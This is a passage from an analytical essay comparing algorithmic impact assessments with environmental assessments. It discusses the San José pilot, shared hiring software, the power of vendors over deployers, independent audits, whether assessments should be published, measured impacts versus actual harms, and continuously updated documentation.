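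Publicity can sometimes change a project without a lawsuit. In *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2025), Young and Kneese describe a pilot in San José, California. The city mounted cameras on a municipal vehicle to train software to recognise potholes, illegal dumping, tents, and vehicles that people were living in. The researchers' institute was already running an assessment with community organisations, and many participants feared that the city would use the system to punish homeless people. After The Guardian reported on the pilot on its front page, the city dropped tents and lived-in vehicles from its aims and concentrated on road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment.

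Young and Kneese credit the newspaper more than the assessment with getting the city to act. Their account is more believable because their own institute ran the assessment, which gave them a reason to claim more credit for it. The San José case supports the wider version of the expectation, but newspapers will never cover more than a few of the systems in use.

### Shared software and missing information

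A quarry company assesses one site and knows its own plans, whereas AI deployers often use the same vendor's software as each other and know little about how it works.

Suppose five employers each use different hiring software, and each program wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, independently of the others. The chance that all five reject the same qualified applicant is 0.1 to the fifth power, or one in 100,000. If all five use the same program in the same way, and it gives the applicant the same score each time, the chance is one in ten. Each employer would report a 10% error rate in both cases, so none of their assessments would show how many qualified applicants are rejected by all five.

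*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined data from one hiring vendor and found evidence of similar outcomes across employers and adverse impact on some groups. The researchers had no independent information on how good the applicants were. This limits the first finding, because several employers may reject the same person for a good reason. It does not limit the second, because adverse impact concerns differences in outcomes between groups. The researchers also had no data from other vendors and knew of no workable way to get it.

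Environmental assessors similarly overlook the combined effects of neighbouring projects. Shared software makes this problem larger and harder to see, which strengthens the expectation about scoping. But unlike with quarries, the vendor can correct the fault for every customer at once.

The information gap affects how assessments are drafted. A recruitment firm may build its product on another company's language model and sell the product to an employer, who has to assess it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) finds that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models leaves large gaps in what firms building on these models can learn about them, because the model's provider keeps broad discretion over what to share. Under the AI Act, written agreements between providers are meant to close such gaps, but a small recruitment firm has little bargaining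 power with a large AI company.

An employer at the end of the AI supply chain has little power over the system's provider. One privacy professional interviewed for *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* pointed to this "power imbalance". Deployers have to carry out the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment, but they may be unable to fix a risk they find in a powerful provider's system. Altiorem's *AI governance behind the scenes*, a summary of research involving more than 60 companies, reports that companies have trouble gathering information and judging whether mitigation works.

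AI assessments may therefore contain reasoning that can't be checked, even when the people who write them are honest. This supports the expectation about drafting but weakens one of the environmental remedies, independent assessment. An independent consultant can correct a quarry company's bias if the company hands over its plans, but an independent assessor of the housing software would need data that the agency itself may not have. AI Now's proposal to settle access before signing the contract addresses this problem more directly.

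### What is easier with software

An agency can test housing software on last year's applications before using it on anyone. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), which auditors wrote about their own work in the Global South, suggests how much such tests can find. The auditors, who worked in small teams on modest budgets, report material problems in every system they examined, including misleading headline figures and bias that remained after developers had removed characteristics such as race or sex from the data. The organisations using the systems had not identified these problems, in several cases because nobody had run the analysis.

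Auditors have an interest in showing that audits find problems, and these auditors attribute their low costs partly to having done several hundred audits. Even so, the problems they found were real. Cheap testing removes an excuse for vague assessments, but it does not give a deployer a reason to test. It weakens the expectations about drafting and follow-up only where somebody wants the results or has a duty to get them.

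Outsiders can sometimes run the test themselves. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an audit showing that commercial face-analysis software made many more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with others. Raji and Buolamwini tested the products again a year later. The companies named in the first audit had substantially reduced their errors for these women, but a company it didn't name had not.

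That comparison is better evidence than most of the environmental record, because it includes a company that faced no public criticism. But it covers only a few companies, and outsiders could test these products because they were commercially available. Metcalf and colleagues (2022) add that companies respond to such audits voluntarily, out of goodwill or to protect their reputation, so an audit alone cannot force change.

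Withdrawing software is also usually easier than closing a working quarry. San José, for example, could change the purpose of its pilot partway through. The claim that leverage ends at launch, which is one reason to expect poor follow-up, is therefore weaker for AI.

The difference shrinks the longer a system is in use. If the welfare agency has cut half its caseworkers because the software saves time, switching the software off will create a backlog of applications. Withdrawing it also doesn't help the families it has already turned away. A regulator would have the most leverage during a pilot or in the first few months, when deployers have the least data to show it.

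### What records are worth if designs do not change

Selbst separates two goals of assessing AI. One is to make builders think about social effects early, while the system is still easy to change. The other is to record their decisions and reasons, so that the public and lawmakers can learn from them. He expects the first goal to fail in firms that only want to comply, because they have enough discretion to do the minimum. He is more hopeful about the second, since regulators could learn how firms make these choices even from incomplete records.

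The environmental and privacy cases support his doubts about the first goal. Developers often started their assessments too late to affect the design, and two US departments with the same legal duty wrote very different assessments of similar chips. His hopes for the second goal need more qualification, because people can learn from a record only if it is specific and someone reads it. British Columbia's environmental office collected developers' compliance reports for years and still could not say whether the promised mitigation had worked.

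Selbst does not think the assessments themselves have to be public. Regulators could read them in confidence and publish the lessons, while full publication might lead firms to write as vaguely as possible. American agencies' "litigation-proof" statements show the worry is reasonable. Metcalf and colleagues (2022) want the public to see at least a system's purpose and limits, how the developer measured fairness, and enough information to compare the developer's claims with the system's actual performance.

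The environmental record supports publishing assessments. Academics used public documents to show how readily developers reclassified harms after promising mitigation, and how often official files on the same mine were inconsistent. Regulators had access to much of this material and had approved many of the projects. A confidential system would depend on the regulator noticing such problems by itself and being willing to publish them.

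Selbst also prefers open questions to Canada's mostly multiple-choice form. Open questions let designers explain their choices, so that others can look for the cause when something goes wrong, whereas fixed questions cover only problems that somebody has already thought of. The argument about learning is sound, but open questions also let people write very little, as the assessment of the Ugandan road showed.

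China's filing system for algorithms offers a closer comparison. It makes companies describe their systems in short written answers. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) cites two scholars who read part of the filing for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media platform, and found it so general that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed it. A good form probably needs fixed questions about known harms and a requirement to explain each answer with evidence.

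Another objection, which Selbst himself raises, is that reformers may get only one chance to pass a law, and a weak assessment duty could use it up. He replies that stricter rules written without the information from assessments would be partly guesswork. A further risk is that legislators remove the duty before it produces any public information, as they did in Colorado.

### Measured impacts and actual harms

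Even an honest, public assessment can measure the wrong thing. *Assembling Accountability*, a report by the research institute Data & Society, gives the example of hiring software with different error rates for men and women. The difference in error rates is the impact, and the harm is that someone unfairly loses the chance of a job. Metcalf and colleagues (2021) argue that assessments turn harms into impacts because organisations need something they can measure and compare, and that the impacts then diverge from the harms. Environmental assessment does the same. For example, a report may forecast the level of a pollutant in a river without saying how many people will become ill.

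Their most striking example is a voluntary assessment of Facebook's effect on human rights in Myanmar. Facebook hired a consultancy to carry it out in 2018, after critics had accused the company of a key role in a conflict that drove 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. The report covered effects on rights such as security and privacy, including the risk that Facebook would fail to remove accounts that incited violence. According to Metcalf and colleagues, it did not mention the refugee crisis. Facebook removed accounts linked to the military after the report and public pressure, so the assessment had some use, but a reader could not have learned from it what had happened to people.

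A system can also do harm while working as intended. Facial recognition that never makes a mistake could still discourage people from attending a protest, and no accuracy test would reveal that. Housing software might correctly predict which families will miss appointments and, as a result, send families in crisis to the back of the queue.

The argument strengthens the expectation about scoping, but it also shows that the proposed test may be too easy, because an agency could estimate an effect such as the number of wrong refusals and still leave out what a refusal does to a family.

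A measure that describes harm more directly may be easier to manipulate. New York's fixed formula covers very little but exposed many bad results, while environmental consultants, who had more freedom, rarely reported significant harm. Regulators who ask only for a fixed number will miss harms, but asking for a full account of people's experience may get them reassuring prose.

Metcalf and colleagues propose involving affected communities and experts from more fields. To connect a chemical in groundwater with a child's difficulties at school, an assessor needs a chemist, a doctor and a psychologist. For the housing software, a statistician could estimate how many families it wrongly refuses, and a housing adviser could contact a sample of them to find out where they slept that month. The agency could still measure the share who became homeless, and that figure would be much closer to the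 harm than an error rate. This would cost more than filling in a form, so few deployers are likely to do it unless they have to.

### Harms that nobody foresees

Christian Sandvig, a researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he feared people could not foresee many of AI's harms, according to openparliament.ca. He said many scandals involved results that nobody, including the developer, would have wanted. He accepted that an assessment might have made some developers think harder, but other results seemed difficult to imagine in advance.

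If he is right, better incentives will not be enough, because even a neutral assessor with plenty of time would miss the same harms. The environmental evidence is more encouraging, since British auditors found very few effects that the assessments had not predicted. But this finding may not apply to AI, because a new use of AI may have no close precedent, while new quarries resemble old ones.

The breadth of AI assessments also makes effects harder to predict. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that environmental, data protection and equality assessments each deal with a single right or a group of related rights, while the EU's new assessment presumably has to consider every fundamental right a system might affect. A small town buying software may not know which expert to ask, whereas a quarry company knows it needs someone who understands groundwater.

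Some harms that surprised everyone were easy to find, such as the problems in *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing*, which were missed mainly because nobody had looked. Sandvig's objection is therefore strongest for new kinds of use and for effects that depend on how people adapt, such as families who stop applying. The objection is another reason to expect gaps in scope, and it makes follow-up more important because an assessment written before launch cannot be the only protection. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* likewise concludes that people need ways to obtain redress as well as a forecast.

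### Documents that keep up with the system

An AI assessment can also become inaccurate within a month of the deployer signing it, because the vendor may update the software every week. Environmental projects change after approval too, but a steelworks changes only a few times during construction. This difference in frequency strengthens the expectation about follow-up more than any other difference between the two fields.

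Mehta and colleagues think American environmental impact statements too often became justifications for projects, and they argue that AI documents have inherited this weakness. They propose "dynamic documentation" in response. Their example is BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot that combined several models and safety filters and used feedback from its users. Testing each part once, on its own, would reveal little about how the whole chatbot behaved after thousands of conversations.

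Mehta and colleagues would build on an existing form called a Reward Report. Designers write down what they want the system to achieve, how they will measure success, how it might fail and which outside groups it will deal with, then log every change. Mehta and colleagues concede that the form does not yet track performance over time, so they would add a standard set of tests, like those researchers already use to compare language models on accuracy, bias and other measures. They would also add feedback from users, sorted by the same measures, which would serve the same purpose as public comments on an environmental statement. One American statement from 2020 drew about 59,000 comments, and sorting that many would be a serious task.

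*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) makes a similar case without prescribing a form. It recommends that organisations track errors, discriminatory outcomes and complaints while a system is in use, and update the assessment after any material change in the model, the provider or the setting.

Continuous records would help with version changes but leave the old incentives in place. The developer would still write the log and could describe a major change as routine maintenance. Standard scores could also stop reflecting the harms, as Metcalf and Moss's team warned, because a language model's score on a general test is a poor guide to who gets a flat. More data is not always more useful, as the fish samples from the Rabbit Lake mine showed.

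A shorter log might do more good. For each update to the housing software, the vendor would record what it changed and how it expected the change to affect errors, for example among applicants with no fixed address. The agency would run the old and new versions on the same past applications, and later add to the log what happened to a sample of the people refused. Anyone with access could then compare the forecast with the result. This works only if the vendor tells the agency about every update, so the purchase contract would have to require it.
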